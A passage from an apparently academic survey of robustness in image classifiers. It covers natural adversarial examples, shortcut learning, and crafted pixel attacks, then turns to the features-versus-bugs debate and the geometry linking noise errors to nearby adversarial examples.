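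A more basic weakness of the list of failures is that it came from looking only at mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues did not count how many pictures belonged to each kind of failure or compare them with pictures the networks got right. Suppose many pictures mislabelled "shovel" contain snow. Showing that snow caused the mistake would require adding or removing the snow and seeing whether the label changed.

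Nobody can recover the counts from the finished test set either, because the second filter changed the proportions of the different confusions. If the network had classified 600 pictures of Persian cats as lynxes and 15 pictures of candles as jack-o'-lanterns, the filter would have left 15 of each, and a confusion that was 40 times as common would now look equally common. The choice of classes had already excluded confusions between similar breeds of dog, and the 15% rule had excluded near misses. The remaining errors are stranger than the average mistake, so a person who browses them will think networks fail more oddly than they do.

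If a few general faults caused most of the errors, we might expect training on some of the pictures to help with the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, and its accuracy on the remaining 20% stayed below 2%. The faults may be too varied for this to work, or about 30 training pictures per class may be too few.

### Shortcut learning

To infer general faults from a list of mistakes, we need a mechanism that explains the mistakes, and the usual candidate is shortcut learning. A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the object. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many failures of deep networks are symptoms of this one problem.

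The rules a network might learn differ in how widely they work. Some fail even on the training images. Others fit the training images but fail on new images from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut works on both but fails on images from other sources, where the intended rule still works.

A small network trained to tell stars from moons demonstrates this. In the training pictures, stars are always in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. At least three rules fit these pictures perfectly: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) and position. Nothing in the pictures indicates that shape is the rule people intended. The network learned position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when stars and moons could appear in any corner.

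An ordinary test set doesn't reveal the problem. Suppose that 95% of cow photographs show grass and 95% of other photographs do not. A rule that answers "cow" whenever it finds grass is right 95% of the time on a test set from the same source, but wrong on every cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that fail this way, and one that reported a "herd of grazing sheep" in a green landscape with no animals. They also cite a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, in part from a metal token on the scan, and used each hospital's pneumonia rate to predict whether a patient had the disease.

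Texture can be a shortcut as well. A standard network labels a picture of a cat "elephant" when the cat's fur has the texture of elephant skin. Texture is a real property of the animal, unlike the grass behind a cow, but the network classifies the image as if texture alone defined the animal.

Geirhos and colleagues do not expect larger datasets alone to solve this, because cows do spend most of their time on grass and larger datasets will show that too. Network design can help in particular cases. Their star and moon network, which connected every pixel to every unit in the next layer, learned a rule about position that a convolutional network could not have learned. People also use context, and recognise an object faster where they expect to see it, but their performance drops much less than a network's when the context is missing.

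This account fits the background and texture errors in ImageNet-A well, but it fits others badly, because a network that misses a tiny or half-hidden object may not be relying on any misleading cue. The account is also easy to overapply, since someone can nearly always find a cue to blame after a network has failed on unfamiliar pictures. It becomes a proper explanation only when an experimenter names the cue in advance and changes it without altering the object.

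Supporters of studying unaltered images also conclude from shortcut learning that "robustness" should cover much more than resistance to small pixel changes. If a network depends on surface cues, anything that disturbs those cues can cause an error, such as fog, a new camera, an unusual background or an attacker. On this view, a perturbation attack is the worst case of a small distribution shift, and a network that withstands small perturbations could still fail under the other kinds of change. They therefore argue that researchers should build harder and more varied test sets instead of concentrating on one kind of attack.

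Geirhos and colleagues count patterns almost invisible to people among the possible shortcuts, and list failures caused by tiny changes alongside failures caused by new backgrounds. If they are right, both kinds of error could reveal the same reliance on shortcuts, so shortcut learning alone is not a reason to favour unaltered images. The advantage of unaltered images is practical, because a person can look at the picture and suggest which cue to test.

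### Cropping and zooming

*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* tested the background explanation on ImageNet-A. The researchers noticed that many of the objects were small and appeared in cluttered or unusual places. They ran a ResNeXt-50 on 100 of the pictures and used Grad-CAM, which marks the regions that most influenced the network's answer. The network classified only 6% of the pictures correctly, and in about 70% of its mistakes the marked region did not overlap the object. It labeled one stingray a "volcano" with 88% confidence, mainly because of the surroundings.

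They then asked ten volunteers to draw a box around the object in each picture and ran the networks again on the contents of the boxes.

| Network | Whole picture | Cropped to the object |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 25.17% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 4.81% | 29.42% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85% | 34.80% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09% | 49.29% |

Cropping removes the background, but it also makes the object larger when the network resizes the picture. To separate the two effects, the researchers repeated the test on ResNet-50 with the object kept at about its original size. Accuracy rose from zero to 16.94%, compared with 25.17% when the crops were enlarged, so roughly two thirds of the gain came from removing the background and the rest from enlarging the object. A network that fails to recognise something only a few pixels wide has hardly been misled by a cue, and the researchers admit that people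 can't recognise many of the smallest objects either.

The ResNet-50 result is open to a statistical objection. The network scores zero on the whole pictures because the filter removed everything it got right, so almost any change to the pictures could raise its score and none could lower it. But this effect seems to be small. A newly trained ResNet-50 would benefit from it too, yet the one Hendrycks and colleagues trained reached only about 2%. In the cropping study, a ResNet-50 trained on larger pictures with the background left in reached 3.91%. Both scores are far below 17%. The gains of ResNeXt-50 and the other networks in the table are also less open to this objection, because those networks were not used to select the pictures.

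The volunteers' boxes gave the networks some help by showing where the object was. An object detector has to find the object on its own, by proposing regions of the picture and classifying each one. A detector built around ResNeXt-101 reached 22.31% on the uncropped pictures, compared with 7.43% for the same network used as an ordinary classifier with larger inputs. So much of the difficulty of ImageNet-A seems to come from finding the object.

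Taesiri and colleagues came to a similar view by a simpler method. They enlarged each picture and kept only the middle, without using any knowledge of where the object was. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0.09% to 14.58%. They found that objects tend to be in the centre much more in ImageNet-A than in ImageNet, and warn that a model could improve its score by learning to zoom in on the middle, which is not what the test set is supposed to measure.

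Taesiri and colleagues also tried 36 different crops of each picture and counted it as solved if any crop gave the right answer. ResNet-50 solved 55.68% of ImageNet-A this way, whereas 36 different guesses among 200 classes would solve 18%. In practice nobody could choose the best crop without knowing the answer, but the result means that the network can often recognise the object when the framing suits it. More than 40% of the pictures remained unsolved, and the researchers conclude that these need better recognition as well as better framing.

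The cropping study reached the same conclusion after removing most of the background from the pictures. The researchers then discarded very small objects and everything that ResNet-50 could now recognise, which left 3,286 cropped pictures. The best of their other networks got 49.57% of these right. People still did much better. Of the four who trained for a comparison test, two dropped out because they scored below 90% on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The remaining two were right on 79.5% and 76.7% of a sample of 600, and at least one of them was right on 92%.

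The remaining mistakes resembled the earlier ones. A red fox was classified as a flamingo and a chameleon as a lynx, perhaps because of their unusual shapes. The researchers again judged the causes by eye. The background is the only item on the original list that these studies changed and measured across the whole test set.

### A background test on new photographs

Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, avoided the problems of choosing individual pictures by choosing a general rule about backgrounds and then testing it on photographs and classifiers not used to choose it. Li cut eight kinds of object out of photographs from COCO, a collection in which people have outlined the objects, and pasted them onto eight kinds of background. Every object was the same size and centred, so neither size nor position could explain a difference between backgrounds.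 Errors on these pictures can show whether a background causes mistakes, although they are not intrinsic errors in the strict sense because the photographs have been altered.

A pairing gives each kind of object a background of its own, for instance trucks on the sea and cats on grass. Eight objects and eight backgrounds allow 40,320 pairings, and Li looked for the hardest. The experiment used 40 classifiers with ImageNet accuracies from 63.1% to 88.9%, split into two halves of similar strength. One half, $S$, chose the pairing. For each object $f$ and background $b$, Li computed the average change in accuracy compared with the same objects on plain grey:

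$$e(f,b) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{m\in S}\big(a_m(f,b) - a_m(f,\varnothing)\big)$$

Here $a_m(f,b)$ is the accuracy of classifier $m$ on object $f$ with background $b$, and $\varnothing$ stands for grey. The hardest pairing is the one with the lowest total. For example, putting an airplane on a building lowers accuracy by 51.3 points and putting a truck on the sea lowers it by 21.4, or 72.7 combined. With the backgrounds swapped, the drops are 36.5 and 6.5 points, or 43.0 combined, so the search ranks the first arrangement as harder.

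Li then tested the other half of the classifiers, comparing their accuracy on the hardest pairing with their average over 200 random pairings of the same objects and backgrounds. Pasting alone can disturb a classifier, so Li also pasted each object back into its own photograph and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers out of 800 changed by more than eight.

On the photographs used to choose the pairing, 18 classifiers passed this check, and their accuracy fell by 7.4 points. This result is inconclusive, because whichever of the 40,320 pairings does worst on one set of photographs does so partly by luck. After allowing for the search, Li could be confident of a fall of only 1.3 points, less than the 3-point minimum set in advance for a fall to count.

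The stronger evidence comes from 1,600 new photographs. The accuracy of the 14 held-out classifiers that passed the check on them fell 6.6 points, from 50.3% with random pairings to 43.7% with the hardest pairing. When Li repeatedly resampled the photographs, the drop was above 4.2 points in 95% of the samples. The size of the drop did not depend much on which classifiers passed, since all 20 together lost 6.5 points against the average of all the combinations. A third set of photographs gave a similar result.

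This supports a general fault better than the list drawn from ImageNet-A does, because Li fixed the rule before testing it on new photographs and held-out classifiers. But the fault is narrower than a failure on all odd backgrounds. On the new photographs, airplanes on buildings lost 22.9 points and trucks on the sea lost 13.9, together about 70% of the total fall. Dogs on the sky lost only 1.3 points, and cars on clouds did slightly better than on random backgrounds. Li then removed airplanes, trucks, buildings and the sea and searched again. The hardest remaining pairing lost 3.0 points, with a lower bound of 0.6. This result missed the standard set in advance.

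The fault also tended to be smaller in classifiers with higher ImageNet accuracy. On the new photographs, the classifiers trained on ImageNet alone lost 7.2 points on average, and those whose documentation listed further training data lost 4.6. More or broader data may therefore weaken this shortcut, even if Geirhos and colleagues are right that size alone will not remove shortcuts in general. The second group had only five classifiers, though, and they may differ from the others in more than their data.

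The shortcut explanation also fits one of the two worst combinations better than the other. Only 2% of COCO's truck photographs contain the sea, so a network could easily have learned to associate the sea with objects other than trucks. But 37% of COCO's airplane photographs contain a building, and airplanes on buildings produced the largest fall. The classifiers learned from ImageNet, not COCO, and a terminal at the edge of a runway is different from a wall filling the whole picture behind the plane. Even so, the rarity of a combination is clearly not enough to predict which backgrounds will cause trouble.

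## The case for studying crafted attacks

If two pictures look identical to a person, a good classifier should give them the same label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered that deep networks often fail to do this. They took a correctly classified image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, and searched for the smallest change $r$ that would make the classifier $f$ answer $l$:

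$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1. They approximated the solution by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for label $l$, trying different weightings until they found a small change that made the network assign label $l$. The search succeeded on every image and every network they studied. In one set of randomly chosen pictures, AlexNet labelled every altered copy "ostrich", although a person could hardly tell the copies from the originals.

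Random changes cause far fewer errors than crafted ones. One small network misclassified only 1.54% of handwritten test digits. Optimised changes with an average size of 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it misclassify every digit it had trained on. Random noise of size 0.3, more than four times as large, made it misclassify only 4.3% of them. In another test, noise made the digits barely readable, but about half were still classified correctly.

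Szegedy and colleagues described these errors as low-probability "pockets" around ordinary images, which random sampling rarely finds but optimisation finds easily. They doubted that the pockets were accidents of a single training run, because some of the altered images also fooled networks trained on different data.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) concluded that even classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts" that determine the right label. It also cautioned against blaming depth for this weakness, since simple linear classifiers share it. People who study crafted attacks mostly agree that a high test score can hide a serious fault and that an attack can expose it.

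### Reasons to test the worst case

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives three common reasons for measuring how well a model withstands attack: to protect it from real attackers, to find out how it behaves in the worst case, and to compare machines with people.

The need for protection is clearest where somebody profits from a mistake, for instance by getting malware past a scanner. Carlini and colleagues admit that a popular example in the literature, altering road signs to fool self-driving cars, may matter less because few people would gain from it. They also accept that the usual norm limits do not match real threats well, but defend them by arguing that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker too. This argument is convincing for attackers who can alter pixels freely, but less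 so for those who can only choose among unaltered photographs.

The case for worst-case testing doesn't depend on there being an attacker at all. Suppose that a system fails on one input in a billion. By the formula for the test set attack, the chance that a million random tests will find at least one failure is

$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.1\%$$

If a system fails on one picture in a billion, it would take about 693 million random tests to have an even chance of seeing a failure. In a smaller test, the system would probably look the same as one that never fails, but a service that processed ten billion pictures a year would meet about ten failures. A gradient search uses the network's own loss to move towards a failure at every step, so it doesn't depend on finding one by chance. Goodfellow's point that security depends on how easily an attacker can find an error, not on how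 common the error is, rests on this difference between random testing and directed search.

Carlini and colleagues argue that if a powerful attacker cannot make a system fail, we have strong evidence that unforeseen randomness won't either. This holds only for the kinds of input the attacker was allowed to try. A successful attack shows that an error exists, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

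A failed attack doesn't prove that a defence works, because the attack may have been poor. Some defences distort the gradients that attacks use to search for errors but leave the errors in place. Researchers call this gradient masking. An attacker can get around it by using a different loss function or by submitting many images and observing the model's outputs. Carlini and colleagues therefore insist that anyone testing a defence should design attacks specifically to defeat it. They also want each defence to come with an exact attacker model, because an experiment can refute a claim to resist all changes below a stated size.

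Third, attacks reveal a difference between machines and people that accuracy on unaltered images does not show. On some tasks a machine is more accurate than people, yet an attacker can reduce its accuracy to that of random guessing with changes that would not trouble a person. The 2013 digit experiments had already hinted that accuracy and resistance to attack are separate qualities. A heavily constrained linear classifier got 20% of test digits wrong, compared with 1.64% for a network, but reducing the linear classifier's accuracy to zero took changes more than twice as large.

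However, the gap between machines and people is probably smaller than the raw attack figures suggest. Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, attacked ImageNet pictures from 20 classes and cut a network's accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%. They then showed each altered picture to five people and asked whether the network's new label was relevant to it. For 22% of the pictures, at least four of the five said yes. In one case, the attack changed the label from "jeep" to "ambulance" on a picture that did contain a red cross.

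*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found a similar problem in the most robust networks. Its best CIFAR-10 model reached 73.71% accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, about 3 points above the previous record. But the measured trends suggested that no amount of extra data or computation would raise accuracy to 100%. People also misclassified many of the attacked images that this model got wrong. Some changes within the usual norm limit had evidently damaged the image so much that the original label was no longer a fair standard. A robust model's remaining errors therefore overstate how far it falls short of human vision, unless the tester removes the images that people cannot recognise either.

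### Training a network on attacked images

None of this explains why the errors exist. They could be defects of the trained network, caused for instance by overfitting, and better training might then remove them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed instead that many attacks work by altering patterns that people don't notice but that help to classify ordinary images.

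They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[y\cdot f(x)] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

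A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust.

Suppose that +1 means "cat" and −1 means "dog". A feature for ear shape has the value +1 or −1 and agrees with the label on 90% of pictures, so its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If an attacker can shift its value by at most 0.3, its usefulness stays at or above 0.5. A faint pattern in the fur agrees with the label on 95% of pictures, so its usefulness is 0.9, but the attacker can shift its value by 2, which lowers its usefulness to −1.1. Training that rewards only accuracy encourages reliance on the fur pattern, which the attacker can then change to make the network misclassify pictures.

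To test whether such features exist in real images, Ilyas and colleagues carried out the following experiment on CIFAR-10:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the original training images.
2. For each image they picked a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that always sent a given class to the same wrong one.
3. They made a small change to the image so that the network would classify it as the target.
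4. They replaced the correct label with the target, so that to a person nearly every image now looked mislabelled.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and labels.
6. They tested the new network on clean test images with the correct labels.

They repeated the experiment on a reduced version of ImageNet. The table gives accuracy on the clean test images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
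|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked towards random targets and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked towards fixed targets and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed targets gave the lowest accuracy but provide the best evidence. Suppose the rule turns every bird into a "cat" and every cat into a "deer". The new network is then trained on birds labelled "cat". If it learned what birds look like to a person, it would label a clean picture of a bird "cat" and be wrong. But it classified 43.7% of the clean images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10. It must therefore have learned something else from the images labelled "cat", which the attack had added and which also occurs in pictures of real cats.

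The results with random targets are less conclusive. An attack can shift even visible features slightly towards the target class, and if those features are otherwise unrelated to the new labels, a network could learn from that shift alone. Gabriel Goh showed that this can happen, and Ilyas and colleagues had included the fixed targets partly to rule it out. Under the fixed rule, the visible features point strongly to the wrong class, and a slight shift can't reverse that.

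In a companion experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features from the training set. They used an adversarially trained network, which relies less on such features. For each training image, they altered an unrelated picture until it produced nearly the same activations in the network's last hidden layer as the original. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way was much more robust than usual. When they made the pictures with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate on clean images but had almost no robustness. The training images therefore partly determine how vulnerable a network is, even when the training method stays the same.

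Ilyas and colleagues conclude that, for a network trained only to be accurate, a tail or ears are no more natural a cue than an equally predictive pattern that people can't see. This may be the best reason to study attacks as well as ordinary mistakes. If a pattern gives the right answer on most unaltered images, the network's errors on such images will reveal little about it, but an attack can show that the network depends on it.

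### Bugs as well as features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that do not use these features. An ordinary PGD attack that turns a dog into a "plane" may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky, and a new network can learn from the blue. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten other networks $f_i$ on the same task and searched for changes that fooled the target network $f$ while the others kept giving the correct label $y$. The search minimised

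$$L(f,x,y_{targ}) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i,x,y)\big]$$

where $y_{targ}$ is the wrong label the attacker wants. These attacks fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but hardly ever worked on a newly trained one.

Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed rule that moved every label on by one class. When trained on images from PGD attacks that changed each number by up to 8/255, the new network classified 23.7% of clean test images correctly. When trained on images from the new attacks, it classified only 2.5% correctly, well below chance. It gave 75.9% of clean images the label that the rule would have assigned, because it had learned to recognise what the pictures visibly showed but with the wrong labels.

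In Nakkiran's results, the balance between visible and hidden cues also depends on the attack. The network trained on the PGD images gave the shifted label on 40.4% of clean images, more often than it gave the correct one. With a different attack, which limited the l2 size of the changes, the network gave the correct label more often (33.2%) than the shifted one (27.3%). So networks learn the hidden cues but don't always rely on them more than on the visible ones.

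An artificial example by Nakkiran shows how attacks can succeed without any hidden cue. The task is to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. But a deep network trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 images, including those with wrong labels, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The network was robust after one pass through the data but became vulnerable as it memorised the mislabelled pictures.

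In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, the original team (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) accepted the result and said they had never meant to claim that all attacks exploit useful features. They had claimed that fixing bugs will not make attacks disappear, because some attacks could still exploit useful features. Nakkiran's attacks are consistent with that narrower claim, but they show that a successful attack is not always evidence of a hidden but useful pattern.

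Eric Wallace raised another objection in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*. He suggested that the experiment was a form of distillation, in which one network learns to copy another from its answers. The new network might do well on clean images because the labels carried information about the first network. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this was close to their own explanation. The copying worked even between networks of different designs, so the new network could not simply have reproduced the first one's weights. It must have learned useful features, or it would have done badly on clean images.

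Their reply gives an example that needs no attack. A fairly accurate network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". A second network trained on that mistake would learn the same association and classify some real frogs correctly. A network can therefore also learn another network's cues from its mistakes on unaltered images. The attacked images differ in that the cues they pass on are invisible to people.

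### What the hidden features might be

The experiment does not identify the hidden features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of the dataset. A few pixels of whisker could be very predictive but also very easy to disturb. If this hypothesis is right, attacks show that networks give too much weight to small details of real objects, a less strange fault than relying on patterns unrelated to the animal.

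*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the hidden features are. Ilyas and colleagues had extracted them from networks trained with labels and then tested them on the same kind of labelled task. The later paper argues that if these features were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should also be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone. It concludes that they are not useful in this broader sense.

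This objection changes what the accuracies in the relabelling experiment mean, though not the accuracies themselves. A feature that helps only with one kind of training on one dataset closely resembles a shortcut, such as the grass behind a cow, except that nobody can see it. Ilyas and colleagues tested on images from the same source as the training data, and a shortcut would work on those images too.

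### Using attacks to find ordinary mistakes

Attacks can also help find errors on unaltered images. Stock and Cisse applied the fast gradient sign method repeatedly to each image and counted the steps it took to change the network's answer. They used images whose answer had not changed after ten steps as prototypes, typical examples of what the network had learned about a class. Images whose answer changed after one step served as "criticisms", examples that did not fit well with what the network had learned about the class.

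In a test of whether these images were informative, people saw six images from each of six classes and were asked to assign a new picture to the right class. Those who saw prototypes and criticisms chosen using the attack were right 57.06% of the time. Those who saw images chosen using the network's confidence were right 49.36% of the time, about the same as with random images.

The method revealed a racial bias in the class "basketball". Black people appeared in 53% of the training pictures and white people in 55%. Among the prototypes that Stock and Cisse inspected, however, 78% included a black person and 44% a white person. About 20% of the criticisms included a black person and about 90% a white person. They then collected pairs of similar photographs from the internet in which the main difference was skin colour. The network labelled the photographs of black people "basketball" and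 gave the others different labels.

Stock and Cisse also found that the network often labelled street lamps against a blue sky as "traffic light". These are intrinsic errors with a cue that a person can name and test. They did not report how often such errors occur, and they chose only a small number of photographs to check the basketball bias. The study is therefore stronger evidence that attacks can suggest where to look for biases than that any one bias is common.

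Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, turned the idea into a procedure for finding a network's mistakes in a large set of unlabelled images when a person has time to check only a few. Checking the images on which the network is least confident finds many mistakes, but it misses those made with high confidence.

For each image they measured how much the pixels had to change before the network changed its answer. They used an attack that needs only the network's answers. It starts from a heavily altered picture with a different label and moves gradually back towards the original, keeping the different label as it goes. A low-confidence answer is usually easy to change, so they subtracted the amount of change typical for answers with the same confidence:

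$$\text{adversarial distance} = \text{observed change} - \text{expected change at that confidence}$$

Suppose that a network's answers with 90% confidence usually change after an average shift of 3 per pixel, but its answer for one image changes after a shift of only 1. That image's adversarial distance is 1 − 3 = −2. The network's confidence in this answer seems too high, so a person should check the image early.

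To score the search, Bennette and colleagues divided the number of errors it found by the number expected from the network's confidence. Twenty answers with 90% confidence should include two errors, so finding eight would give a score of 4. They tested the method on a network trained to tell cats from dogs using images that included no black cats. The method scored 4 after 20 checks and more than 2 after 50, while random checking and the other methods scored about 1. Many of the errors were dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds, which the network had confidently labelled "cat".

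The researchers planted this fault by removing the black cats, and they also planted the faults in their other two tests, on faces and shoes. Their results show that attacks can speed up the search for a known kind of fault, but they do not show how well the method would work on faults that nobody planted. The search may work because many misclassified images are very close to being classified correctly, as Rozsa and colleagues had found with faces, and the attack measures how close each one is.

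### Attack research in 2025 and 2026

In *Position*, Carlini, Javier Rando, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr say that after a decade of slow progress against small pixel changes, researchers still do not fully understand why these changes fool networks. Theorists continue to work on the problem, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

*Position* compares this old problem with attacks on language models, which try to make a model produce harmful text or follow an intruder's instructions. With images, everyone can agree on what the attacker may do and whether the attack worked, and a gradient search finds better attacks than a person could. Text is harder to search because it consists of separate symbols, so an attacker can't change a word slightly in the direction of the gradient. People still find stronger attacks on language models than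 programs do, so developers can't automatically train a model against the worst case and tend to train it against attacks they already know.

Evaluation has become harder too. Whether a reply is harmful is partly subjective, and researchers often use another language model to decide, which makes mistakes and can itself be attacked. Some of these automatic judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. Companies change many of the tested models without notice, so other researchers can't reliably repeat a result.

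The four researchers see two good reasons to continue studying attacks: to expose real security problems and to understand how models fail. They ask researchers to state which purpose each paper serves. To understand failures, they recommend studying narrow, well-defined problems such as small pixel changes, because progress on them can be measured. They argue that a field that can't solve these problems is unlikely to solve vaguer ones. They also discuss the opposing view that the problems now look harder because the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. The best image defences seem not to work against other attackers, which gives this view some support.

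*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) serves the second purpose. It takes up the dispute between Ilyas and colleagues and Nakkiran, and separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. A single robustness score counts both kinds of failure alike. Yet retraining the same network from a new random start might remove a particular blind spot, but it would not remove a predictive pattern from the training images, so the new network could still learn it.

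## The view that both come from the same errors

Ford and colleagues argue that we don't need hidden features or blind spots to explain why errors lie so close to ordinary photographs. If we add random noise to each of many copies of a photograph, a network will often misclassify a few of them. They claim that, given how often this happens, we should expect an error very close to the clean photograph too. On this view, mistakes on noisy copies and perturbation attacks come from the same error set, and an attack looks for the point in that set nearest to the clean photograph.

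### The linear case

Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by comparing weighted sums of the pixel values, so its answer changes at a flat boundary. If it labels an image $x_0$ correctly, and noise doesn't change the correct label, it misclassifies exactly the noisy copies that fall on the far side of the boundary. Let $d$ be the straight-line (l2) distance from $x_0$ to the boundary.

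We make a noisy copy of an image by adding Gaussian noise, a separate random number for each of the $n$ pixel values. Each number comes from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, which is roughly the size of a typical draw.

Only movement straight towards the boundary can carry the image across it. Let $u$ be an arrow of length 1 pointing that way and $z$ the list of random numbers. The noise moves the image towards the boundary by

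$$u\cdot z = \sum_i u_i z_i$$

A weighted sum of independent draws from a bell curve also follows a bell curve. Its variance, the square of its standard deviation, is $\sigma^2\sum_i u_i^2$, which equals $\sigma^2$ because $u$ has length 1. The movement towards the boundary therefore has standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has.

A copy is an error when this movement exceeds $d$. If $\mu$ is the share of copies that are errors, then

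$$\mu = P(u\cdot z > d) = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below $t$. Solving for $d$ gives

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\Phi$, so it turns a share back into a position on the curve. That position is negative for any share below one half, so the minus sign makes the distance positive.

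Ford and colleagues give an example with pixel values from 0 to 1, $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%. Since 1% of a standard bell curve lies below −2.33, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, away. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy lies 5.54 away from the original, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error. On the 0-to-255 scale, the noise changes a typical number by about 25, while changing every number by about 1 would cover the distance of 0.23.

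### Why the gap grows with dimension

All $n$ random numbers contribute to the length of the noise, but only the noise's component along $u$ affects whether a copy crosses the boundary. The square of each random number averages $\sigma^2$, so the squares add up to about $n\sigma^2$ and the noise is about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ long. As $n$ grows, the noisy copies move farther away while the nearest error stays 0.23 away. With three numbers per image, a typical copy would be 0.17 away, closer than the error. With 150,528 numbers, a common input size for ImageNet networks, it would be 38.8 away, about 167 times as far as the error.

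We can also picture this with a sphere. In many dimensions, nearly all the noisy copies lie close to the surface of a sphere of radius $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ around the clean image, and the boundary cuts off a cap that contains the errors. On an ordinary sphere, a plane that cuts off 1% of the surface is 98% of the way from the centre to the edge. In 3,072 dimensions it is only about 4% of the way, because nearly all the surface lies close to the equator.

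Lowering the error rate under noise doesn't push the nearest error very far away. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the nearest error is 0.13 away when the error rate is 10%, 0.31 away when it is 0.1% and 0.48 away when it is one in a million. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with very heavy noise ($\sigma = 0.6$), the error rate would have to fall below $10^{-15}$ before the nearest error was more than 5 away. They say that changes smaller than 5 are almost imperceptible on ImageNet pictures.

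Networks are far from such rates. One trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images with $\sigma = 0.15$ correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images. The errors were also spread across many images. For a network trained and tested at $\sigma = 0.1$, about 40% of test images had a noise error rate of at least one in a thousand.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had already studied this geometry by asking how far an image must move in a random direction before the classifier's answer changes. For a flat boundary in $n$ dimensions, that distance is about $\sqrt{n}$ times the distance to the nearest error. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, extended this kind of result to Gaussian noise and to uniform noise within an $\ell_p$ norm limit.

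### A bound for any error set

Deep networks do not have flat boundaries, so the linear formula might not apply to them. Ford and colleagues therefore also use an older theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for an error set of any shape. It concerns the distance to the nearest error from a typical noisy copy, not from the clean image.

Let $q$ be the source of noisy copies of one image and $\mu$ the share of them in the error set $E$. Write $\epsilon^*_q(E)$ for the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error, so that half the copies are at least this close to one. If $\mu$ is below one half, then

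$$\epsilon^*_q(E) \le -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

The right-hand side is the same expression as in the linear formula. The two sides are equal when the errors fill one side of a flat boundary. If the errors form any other shape with the same error rate, they are at least as close to the typical noisy copy as they would be with a flat boundary.

The isoperimetric inequality implies that, of all fields with a given area, a round one needs the least fence and so has the least land just outside it. In the Gaussian version, probability replaces area. Of all sets with a given probability, the one with the least probability just outside it is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Breaking the error set into scattered patches with the same total probability would therefore put more noisy copies near an error.

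A fuller form of the theorem bounds the share of noisy copies within any distance $\epsilon$ of an error:

$$P_{x\sim q}[d(x,E)\le\epsilon] \ge \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\epsilon/\sigma\big)$$

If the noise has $\sigma = 0.1$ and the network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies, at least 9% of the copies are within 0.1 of an error, at least half are within 0.23 and at least 95% are within 0.4. No training method or network design can avoid this without lowering the error rate in noise.

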